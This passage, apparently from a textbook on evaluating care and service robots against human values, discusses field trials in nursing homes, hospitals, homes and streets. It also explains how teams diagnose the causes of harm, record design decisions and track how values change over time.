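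Sakura tried the robots for six weeks and then gave them up. Allison's review of *Robots Won't Save Japan* reports that the director thought none of them had saved enough time. Staff might have become quicker with more practice, but Hug would still have been large, and they would still have had to fetch it. Wright also found substantial evidence from other Japanese homes that staff and residents had largely stopped using their robots within a few months. Sakura's staff were not against technology in general. They kept their records on iPads, and the home later adopted robotic vacuum cleaners, which took over a job the carers did not want.

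Wright's account of Paro shows how hard it is to interpret observed behaviour. A resident with dementia, Ito, grew very fond of the robot seal. She wanted to eat with it and take it to her room, and she spoke to people less often. Some staff thought Paro was good for her, while others feared that she was retreating into her own world. Hundt objects that Wright describes the staff's worries in detail but says little about Ito's own view. Hundt suggests that she may have found the common room too noisy and that Paro may have given her a polite reason to leave. This is only a possibility, since Hundt had no evidence from Ito either, but an observer could have checked it. If Ito left the seal behind when the room was quiet, noise would be a better explanation than withdrawal.

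### Why other studies found relief

By contrast, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, used a 2017 national survey of Japanese nursing homes and found that homes with robots had less difficulty keeping staff. Robots also increased the number of carers and nurses on flexible contracts.

Homes that buy robots may be richer or better managed, so a simple comparison with other homes would be misleading. Eggleston and colleagues therefore used differences in robot subsidies between Japan's prefectures, some of which paid up to half the price of a robot. If homes in prefectures with more generous subsidies were otherwise like homes elsewhere, later differences in staffing can be attributed to the robots. Prefectures with and without subsidies looked similar beforehand. But the subsidies came from a fund for improving long-term care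 in general, so prefectures that subsidised robots may also have helped care workers in other ways.

The two results can both be right. The survey counted monitoring systems as robots, and some of these cover several beds in a room and don't have to be pushed down a corridor before each use. A home with many sensors may save its night staff many walks, whereas using Hug added a walk for Sakura's staff. The studies also measured different things. Wright saw what happened during a shift, but could not tell whether robots affect how many people leave their jobs across the country. The survey could detect a change in staffing, but could not show what had caused it inside the home.

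Whether a home chose its robots may also matter. The subsidy method mainly measures robots' effects in homes that bought them because of the subsidy, and managers who expected a robot to be a nuisance could decline the money. Sakura tried its robots and decided against them, so the effects seen there may be weak evidence about homes that chose a robot for a problem they already had.

The rise in flexible contracts may have let people who could not work full-time keep working in care, or it may have replaced secure jobs with insecure ones. Wright warned that robots could make care work more precarious, and the survey finding neither confirms nor refutes this. Researchers would have to ask the workers whether they had wanted a flexible contract.

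### Making room on the pavement

Staff can complain to a manager about a robot, but people on a pavement may meet one for only a few seconds and never learn who owns it. In *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) used video to study what people do when delivery robots come past. They call part of this *accommodation work*, the effort people make to fit the robot into street life.

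In this kind of video analysis, researchers replay a short encounter many times and write down the order in which everyone looks, slows, turns or speaks. The order shows who gave way to whom. Suppose a robot rolls past a café without stopping. Its log shows a smooth trip, but the video may show that a waiter pulled in a chair and a father steered his pram around a lamp post to let the robot through. Pelikan and colleagues argue for studying the whole deployment, including the long stretches when nobody is trying to interact with the robot.

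Liang and colleagues describe robots in public that halt abruptly, so that startled passers-by have to dodge them. Observers should note whether the person behind the robot had to step into the road, even though an engineer may count the halt as a collision avoided.

Most people can easily step aside for a robot, but a wheelchair user may have no other way round. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, described crossing a busy road in her wheelchair and finding a delivery robot stopped on the kerb ramp she needed. She was still in the street when the lights changed, and the university suspended the trial. In September 2025, a widely shared video from West Hollywood, California, showed a man on a mobility scooter colliding with a delivery robot.

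Operators commonly reply that their robots detect pedestrians and give way to them, and that a remote supervisor can take over. This is a fair answer to the fear that a robot will hit someone, but not to Ackerman's complaint, because a robot that gives way by standing still can block a ramp completely. A better test is whether the robot leaves enough room for a wheelchair and, if it doesn't, how quickly it moves out of the way.

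Governments disagree about whether to allow delivery robots on pavements. Pennsylvania classed them as pedestrians in 2020, while Toronto banned them in 2021 after disability advocates objected. In Chicago, residents petitioned the city in late 2025 to suspend its pilot until it had released data on safety and accessibility. Pilots can supply such data before robots become common. Bu and colleagues list Pittsburgh, Detroit, San Jose and Miami-Dade County among the places that have run them to help develop policy.

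A pilot that only counts incidents may miss the people most at risk. If a robot passes 2,000 pedestrians and one in 200 uses a wheelchair, it encounters only ten wheelchair users. Even if it blocks none of them, the true rate of blocking could be as high as 26%, yet the operator can truthfully report 2,000 encounters without a complaint. The team should therefore pay wheelchair users and blind people to travel the route while the robot is working. It should also ask whether anyone has started to avoid the street, since video won't show people who stay away.

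### Deciding whose costs to count

The practical rule is to decide before the trial whose costs the team will count, and how. The list of stakeholders is the place to start, but a name on a list does nothing unless someone measures what happens to that person. For a hospital delivery robot, part of the plan might look like this:

| Who | Possible cost | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Ward nurse | Interruptions, sorting deliveries | Task interrupted, minutes spent, who finished the task |
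| Porter | Trips to load, clean or free the robot | Calls for help, and whether anyone was free |
| Patient or visitor | A blocked corridor, a startling stop | Who moved aside, and how far |
| Wheelchair user | No way past | Width left free, time spent waiting |

*Study protocol for the implementation and evaluation of a digital-robotic-based intervention* describes plans to test a service robot and a messaging app on a nuclear medicine ward in a German hospital. The researchers planned to observe how far nurses walked and how much time they spent on tasks other than care, give them a workload questionnaire, and interview them. Siwek and Świetlicka cite a seven-month study of what appears to be the same ward, in which the robot and app had no direct effect on nurses' walking distances or stress, a result that counting deliveries alone would not have shown.

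The plan should also specify how to report the results. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) recommends judging robots by their effects on staff, not by the number of trips alone. But a single total of minutes saved can hide work shifted from one group to another. In the TUG study, an hour saved for a technician did not make up for an hour added for a nurse unless the hospital moved staff or money to the ward. Reporting each group separately keeps that decision visible. Whoever pays for the robot has a reason to keep the list of groups short, so someone outside the project should be able to add to it. The team should also set aside some hours for open observation, because the person most burdened by the robot may be someone nobody thought to list.

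## From field findings to a changed design

A team that has found a harm in the field still has to work out what to change. The robot may be faulty, or it may work as specified and cause harm because the designers specified the wrong thing. If the team corrects the wrong part of the design, the harm continues. For instance, a quieter loudspeaker does not help someone who is embarrassed to be seen with a robot.

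### Five explanations for a bad result

In a hypothetical trial, 12 residents of a housing complex for older people each live with the medicine robot for three months. Eight switch off its reminders when visitors come, and five of those eight forget to switch them back on and miss a dose.

The researchers should first check that the finding is real and that it matters. A log may record a power cut as a resident's choice, and a resident whose daughter reminds her over lunch loses nothing by silencing the robot. The missed doses make this result bad. A team that looked only at its autonomy chart might have reported a success, because the chart counted it in the robot's favour when people changed settings without help.

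Five explanations are then possible.

| Explanation | How it accounts for the switching off | Evidence for it | What the team changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot did not meet the requirement | It should lower its voice when people are talking, but it does not | A test in the flat with two people in conversation | The robot |
| The requirement did not express the norm | Nobody should learn about her medicine unless she agrees. The robot never names the medicine, as required, but "time for your two o'clock" tells a guest enough | Guests can say what the reminder was for | The requirement, for example to a silent signal |
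| The norm did not express the value | She can switch reminders off, as the norm on autonomy demands, but then nothing reminds her | She says she wanted a reminder in some other form | The norm, so that it covers how the robot reminds her as well as whether it does |
| A value was missing | Nobody had considered dignity. She does not want her friends to see that she needs a robot | She also hides the robot, but leaves it on for the nurse | The list of values, and the norms and requirements below it |
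| The priority was wrong | The team put punctual doses ahead of undisturbed company, even for medicine that can wait | She accepts a later reminder, and the prescriber says a delay of an hour is harmless | Which value comes first in this situation |

The first three explanations go up the values hierarchy one level at a time. Checking them in that order makes sense because testing a loudspeaker takes an afternoon, while revising a list of values can take months. But prototypes nearly always have some fault, and a team that finds one may stop looking. The team therefore needs evidence that distinguishes between the explanations.

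The researchers could start by asking which visitors prompt a resident to switch the robot off. If she does it for everyone, including the nurse, the interruption is the likely cause. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (Xu, Kirkorian and colleagues, 2026) describes a mother in a real trial who sometimes switched off the family's robot because it stood near her and its reminders for other people distracted her. If the resident does it only for friends, a concern for privacy or dignity is more likely. The researchers could then lend her a wristband that vibrates silently. If she keeps it on during visits, the spoken reminder was the problem. If she takes it off and wheels the robot into the bedroom, she probably does not want to be seen needing help.

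Earlier research makes the dignity explanation plausible without proving it. In *Between Fear and Trust* (2022), older people who had tried Gymmy, a training robot, and did not want to keep it still recommended it for others who were lonely or disabled. They may have been distancing themselves from those groups, but they had also found the robot disappointing to talk to. *Assistive Robots and Reasonable Work Assignment Reduce Perceived Stigma* (2026) cites research in which fear of stigma made older adults reluctant to have social robots at home, but notes that much of the literature on stigma is about other assistive devices.

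If residents have different reasons for the same action, the team may need to offer several kinds of reminder instead of a single new design.

Any of the five explanations can also lead to a decision not to deploy the robot. That is the right decision if no version meets the minimum on every value, or if something simpler works equally well. For example, if the wristband works, the residents may not need the robot. Alternatively, the team can withdraw the robot only from the people it does not suit. The team should agree before the trial on which results would end the project.

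### What to write down

A record of the decision lets someone who was not there check it, and lets the team notice later if it was wrong. For the invented trial, it might contain:

- *The finding.* Eight of 12 residents switched reminders off during visits, and five of them later missed a dose.
- *The robot tested.* The hardware, the software version and any AI model it used, with dates.
- *The explanations considered.* The robot lowered its voice correctly in all 12 flats, so a fault is unlikely. Six of the eight residents kept a silent wristband on during visits. The other two took it off and hid the robot.
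- *The change.* The six get the wristband, which corrects a requirement. Dignity joins the list of values. The two who hid the robot get an ordinary watch with an alarm, and the robot leaves.
- *Side effects.* The wristband needs charging, and an aide will have to do this for two residents.
- *Who decided and who disagreed.* One son wanted his mother to keep the robot.
- *The next check.* If anyone misses a dose after a visit in the next eight weeks, the team reopens the question.

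The entry on the AI model is easy to leave out, but without the exact version, nobody can tell later whether a new result comes from the redesign or from a different model. *Designing Robots for Families* (Xu, Michaelis and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact dated version of the model that interpreted the reminder robot's pictures.

### Repairs and revisions over 130 weeks

During the long trial in ten older people's apartments in Italy and Spain in 2019 and 2020, a team revised a robot while people were living with it. The robot, Giraff-X, drove up to its users, who lived alone, to remind them of activities, ask questions that tracked their mental state, or ask them to step on a connected scale. When a user reported something strange, technicians could replay what the robot and the sensors in the home had done. Luperto describes several of these investigations.

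One night at midnight, a microphone wrongly registered a call for help. The robot spent half an hour looking for the resident, who was in his bedroom with the door closed. It then got stuck at another door and woke him by asking for assistance. He cancelled the task and went back to bed, but two hours later it woke him again because its battery was nearly empty. The robots normally stayed still at night, except to answer calls for help. The team had tested how the robot handled a false alarm, a person it could not reach, and night-time, but the three had never occurred together. The technicians explained the events to the man and added further safeguards against unwanted night-time activity. Across the trial, the fixes came to include keeping the robots silent and their screens dark from ten in the evening until nine in the morning.

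In other cases the robot worked as specified, but the specification was at fault. For example, the robot asked people to weigh themselves before breakfast in their pyjamas, although it could not tell whether they had already eaten or dressed. People who had done so could not comply and complained, so the team changed the request to simply ask them to use the scale. This removed the frustration, but weights taken at different hours and in different clothes are harder to compare. A decision record should mention this loss so that a clinician does not later mistake the weight of clothing for a change in health.

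Clinicians had also wanted the robot to ask random open questions, such as what the person in the next seat on the bus had been wearing. Users could not see the point and reported that the robot was broken or "had gone insane". The replay showed no malfunction, and the team dropped the questions immediately. The design had addressed the clinicians' need for information but not users' need to understand why a machine in their home was questioning them. Explaining the purpose might have been enough, but the team did not try this, so the trial does not show whether the questions themselves were unacceptable.

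Sometimes the team solved a problem without changing the robot. Several people thought it had failed because it stood motionless after talking to them, when in fact they were blocking its way back to the charger. Once a technician explained this, they stepped aside and stopped worrying. This solution was quick, but a family that bought the same robot without a technician to call would have the same problem.

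About four in five of the fixes on the team's partial list addressed problems found through monitoring and users' reports in the homes. Preliminary tests led to only the remaining fifth, even though they had been thorough. In one of these tests, the robot approached a resident 116 times in nine days.

The repairs made the robot easier to live with, but it is less clear that they made it useful. At the end, the median score was 5 out of 5 for feeling safe while the robot moved, but 2 for whether its movement around the home helped with everyday tasks. The man it had woken twice gave it 5 for safety and 1 for help. Luperto notes that the question about everyday tasks was ambiguous in translation, so the low score should be read with some caution. Still, a team can fix every reported fault without finding out whether people need the robot, because people rarely call a technician about a robot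 that works but is of little use to them.

The conclusion that remote supervision increased acceptance is also uncertain, because no group lived with the robot without that supervision. The robots changed during the trial, so the averages combine results from different versions. Four of the 14 participants do not appear in the results. One dropped out because of a poor internet connection, and another, who was 92, kept the system switched off throughout. His refusal is one of the most important results for an evaluation of human values, although leaving him out is reasonable when measuring how well the robot finds people.

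A hospital trial with a different robot raises the same difficulty. *Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare* (2024) reports that poor speech recognition and a narrow choice of topics frustrated patients in the first round. The team improved both, and the robot was clearly more acceptable and usable in the second round. But some patients had refused to deal with it at all, for reasons that included its size and ethical concerns, which better speech recognition does not address.

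### A robot between home and school

Families can change a design before the main trial begins. For the study in which the mother switched the robot off, Xu, Kirkorian and their team interviewed 14 families about school and then took a working prototype to ten of them. The robot, a Misty II, went through a checklist with children in the morning, talked with them about their school day and helped the family plan the next day. Seven families wanted it to repeat the morning checklist more often, while two found repetition annoying. Two thought it asked too many questions about school. The team refined the robot in response, then left it with the same ten families for about a week.

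In *Designing Robots for Families*, the researchers added four buttons to the screen of their reminder robot after planning sessions with ten families. One set a privacy mode, and two let family members leave and read messages.

Other findings from the week with the home and school robot became recommendations for future designs. The robot told one child to pack lunch while the child was eating breakfast, and it gave reminders to children who were not yet awake. Xu and colleagues suggest that a robot could detect whether a child is up, present or already busy. This would make reminders less annoying, but the robot would have to observe the home more. The reminder robot in the other study already works this way. It photographs the room and, if it detects something relevant, sends the picture to an AI model in the cloud. A change that improves timing can therefore create a privacy problem,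 so the team has to check the new design against all the values again.

Usage figures could also have misled the redesign team. In one family, the children completed the robot's main activities very consistently, even at weekends, because their father insisted. One compared it to cleaning a bedroom. They said they would probably still use the robot occasionally if they could do so on their own terms. A team that relied on the usage log would have kept the part of the arrangement the children disliked.

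Nine of the ten families felt that the robot had helped with communication about school. However, they had all helped to design it, which may have made them more likely to find it useful. Xu and colleagues recommend testing it with new families.

### How much to hand over to the robot

A designer who wants to support users' autonomy has to decide how much the robot should do by itself. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026) shows that users can change their minds about this within weeks. Five blind people and one with low vision walked through a museum with a suitcase-shaped guide robot once a week for three weeks. When people or objects blocked the way, participants could speak up themselves, move the obstacle, or press a button to make the robot say "Excuse me, please move" or ask for help. They could also wait, as the robot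 often found a way round.

The table shows how often participants let the robot do the talking, as a share of the times they did something about a blockage.

| Participant | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0% | 57% | 13% |
| P2 | 83% | 88% | 93% |
| P3 | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| P4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| P5 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| P6 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The average rose from 48% in the first week to 77% in the second and then stayed there, but hardly anyone followed that pattern. P5 changed almost completely after one session, P6 changed gradually, and P4 never changed. P1 delegated in the second week and then largely stopped.

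The participants' reasons explain these patterns. P1 said he had not wanted to delegate at first because "I've always wanted to do the same things as sighted people". In the second week the museum was crowded and noisy and his voice did not carry, so he used the robot's. He may have wanted independence as much as before, but speaking for himself did not work in those conditions. P4 said she was not good at calling out to strangers, so the robot let her ask for things she might otherwise have gone without.

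If researchers had treated every delegated request as a loss of autonomy, P4 would have had the worst score, even though she was doing what she preferred. Under Sorell and Draper's distinction between autonomy and independence, P4 depended on the robot to speak but kept her autonomy because she decided when it spoke. A better indicator would be whether people could choose freely each time and whether the robot did what they chose.

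The design should therefore keep both options available every time, however often someone has picked one of them. Hata and colleagues suggest that future robots might adapt by learning from a user's earlier behaviour. This could save P4 effort, but a robot that had learned from P1's second week might have spoken for him in the third, when he wanted to speak for himself. A safer design would have the robot suggest a setting and let the person accept it. The first session is also a poor basis for a permanent default, since it would have given P5 and P6 a robot that rarely spoke for them.

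People also need to know what the robot is doing before they can decide whether to step in. P2 gradually learned that the robot was looking for a path when it shuffled back and forth, and she waited. If the robot announced this, new users wouldn't have to guess. Being free to delegate was of little use when the robot got stuck against a slanted wall. Participants had to ask for help, and several said they would be uncomfortable asking strangers to move such a heavy machine.

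The study is good evidence that preferences expressed on the first day can be unstable, but weak evidence about where they settle. P1's figures come from four requests out of seven in the second week and one out of eight in the third, so a few noisy minutes could have produced the difference. The obstacles changed each week, from a foam block to suitcases to a pram, and the second session took place on another floor. Experimenters played many of the people in the way and reliably moved when asked, which may have made delegation look more effective than it would be in a railway station.

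### Why findings do not always carry over

A finding may depend on the building and the robot. The apartments in the 130-week trial had no pets, rugs or stairs, so its fixes for robots getting stuck may not be enough elsewhere. *Introducing M* (2026), which presents a modular social robot, says each research area has come to rely on a few robots that are either commercially fragile or confined to the laboratories that built them. Other teams therefore struggle to repeat studies and have to solve the same engineering problems again. Before changing a product for everyone, a maker should test the change in at least one other kind of home.

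Findings also become dated as robots gain new abilities. Pineda and colleagues note that much of the research on long deployments in public predates robots that converse through large language models. If people in an earlier trial lost interest because a robot kept repeating itself, that result is little help in predicting how they would respond to a robot that can talk about almost anything. The newer robot may still fail to hold their interest, and holding it may not be good for them.

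The robot can change during the trial. Developers repair faults, as they should, and the makers of the Hangzhou devices plan to adapt them in response to feedback. A cloud service may also replace the model behind a robot's speech without anyone touching the machine. If the invented medicine robot accepted refusals in March and its manufacturer updated the software in April, the March results no longer show what it does. The team can delay updates that are not urgent, record the date of any that go ahead, and repeat a short set of tests after each, beginning with a refused pretend dose. Security updates should not wait for the end of a trial, even if they complicate the analysis.

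Some makers cannot act on findings, as when the company behind Moxie closed, and others choose not to. Researchers can seldom force them to. A care provider has more power because it can make payment depend on a correction, such as adding a silent reminder within three months, and return the robots if the maker does not deliver it. An older person who bought one robot with her savings has much less influence, so regulators and consumer organisations need to see the findings too.

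### When values change with use

Even a correct diagnosis can become outdated, because values can change after a technology is in use. Van de Poel distinguishes five kinds of change. A new value may emerge in society, as sustainability did in the late twentieth century. An existing value may become relevant to a technology for the first time, or become more or less important relative to other values. People may also come to understand a value differently. Google Glass, which was a pair of glasses with a camera, made people feel that their privacy was under threat even when it was not recording, so designers had to consider privacy of space as well as of information. Finally, the requirements that follow from a value may change, as when a new material calls for different safety rules.

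If the woman in the invented example begins to care more about her safety after a fall, the team needs to revisit the priorities. If she cares as much about privacy as before but now has a lodger, only the requirements need to change. Zhong and Schmiedel expect that the values they found in the Swiss nursing home, and how people rank them, may also change over time, and they call for longer studies to find out.

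An apparent change of values may only be resignation. A resident who objected to a camera in January and no longer mentions it in July may have come to like it, or she may have given up objecting. The team can offer to remove it without disadvantage to her and see what she says. A planned break from the robot, like the one that can test for lasting benefits, lets her compare living with and without the robot before she answers.

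Monitoring therefore has to continue after the trial, when there may be no researcher to visit. It is also needed because, as Van de Poel points out, people can respond to a design in ways that cancel its benefits. A device that uses less energy is cheaper to run, so people may use it more and save nothing. Similarly, if a robot frees an hour of a carer's day for conversation, a manager may give that carer another resident. A provider could check once a year who has switched functions off, who has returned the robot and how staff spend their time, and could interview a few users. It should collect no more data than this monitoring requires. The records that let Luperto's team explain a midnight disturbance also showed roughly which room a person was in, and a company could keep such records for years.

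### Does work on values change what engineers build?

Evaluating robots against human values is worthwhile only if it leads to different robots, and there is surprisingly little research on whether it does. In *A robot with human values*, Giesbers, Rijswijk and colleagues (2025) applied value sensitive design to a robotic system for agriculture and food, then assessed what the method had added. They concluded that it broadened the technical researchers' view of non-technical requirements. This is useful because engineers are unlikely to build for a need they have not considered, but a broader view does not by itself change the robot's design.

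They also found five limitations in the method. It gave no clear guidance on conflicting values, and the best time to use it was uncertain. It was less effective when another company supplied the technology, because the people discussing values were not the people designing the parts. It did not allow for values that vary with time and place, and turning values into requirements engineers could use remained difficult. Some of these problems have partial remedies, such as thresholds for conflicts and values hierarchies for requirements. Outsourcing is harder to deal with. A care robot's speech, navigation and cameras may come from three suppliers, and a team that wants a microphone to stay off until after a reminder may find that the supplier's software does not allow it. The team would have to put that requirement in the purchase contract, so it would need to work on values before choosing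 the parts.

One agricultural project cannot show how the method performs in general. Van de Poel wrote in 2024 that there seemed to be few good examples of teams that had designed for several values from start to finish and had the results systematically evaluated. The early stages, such as finding values and resolving conflicts between them, had received much more attention than building, operating and maintaining the technology.

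A direct test would give two groups of engineers the same brief, have only one group use value sensitive design, and let people live with both robots without knowing which was which. Because two robots would differ for many other reasons, a convincing test would need several teams on each side, and it would be expensive. A cheaper first step would be for a reviewer to go through the decision records and check, for each change to a robot, which finding prompted it and whether the engineers had already planned it. In the 130-week trial, the engineers would probably have repaired the charging faults anyway, but the questions about strangers on buses were removed only because the people who had to answer them objected.
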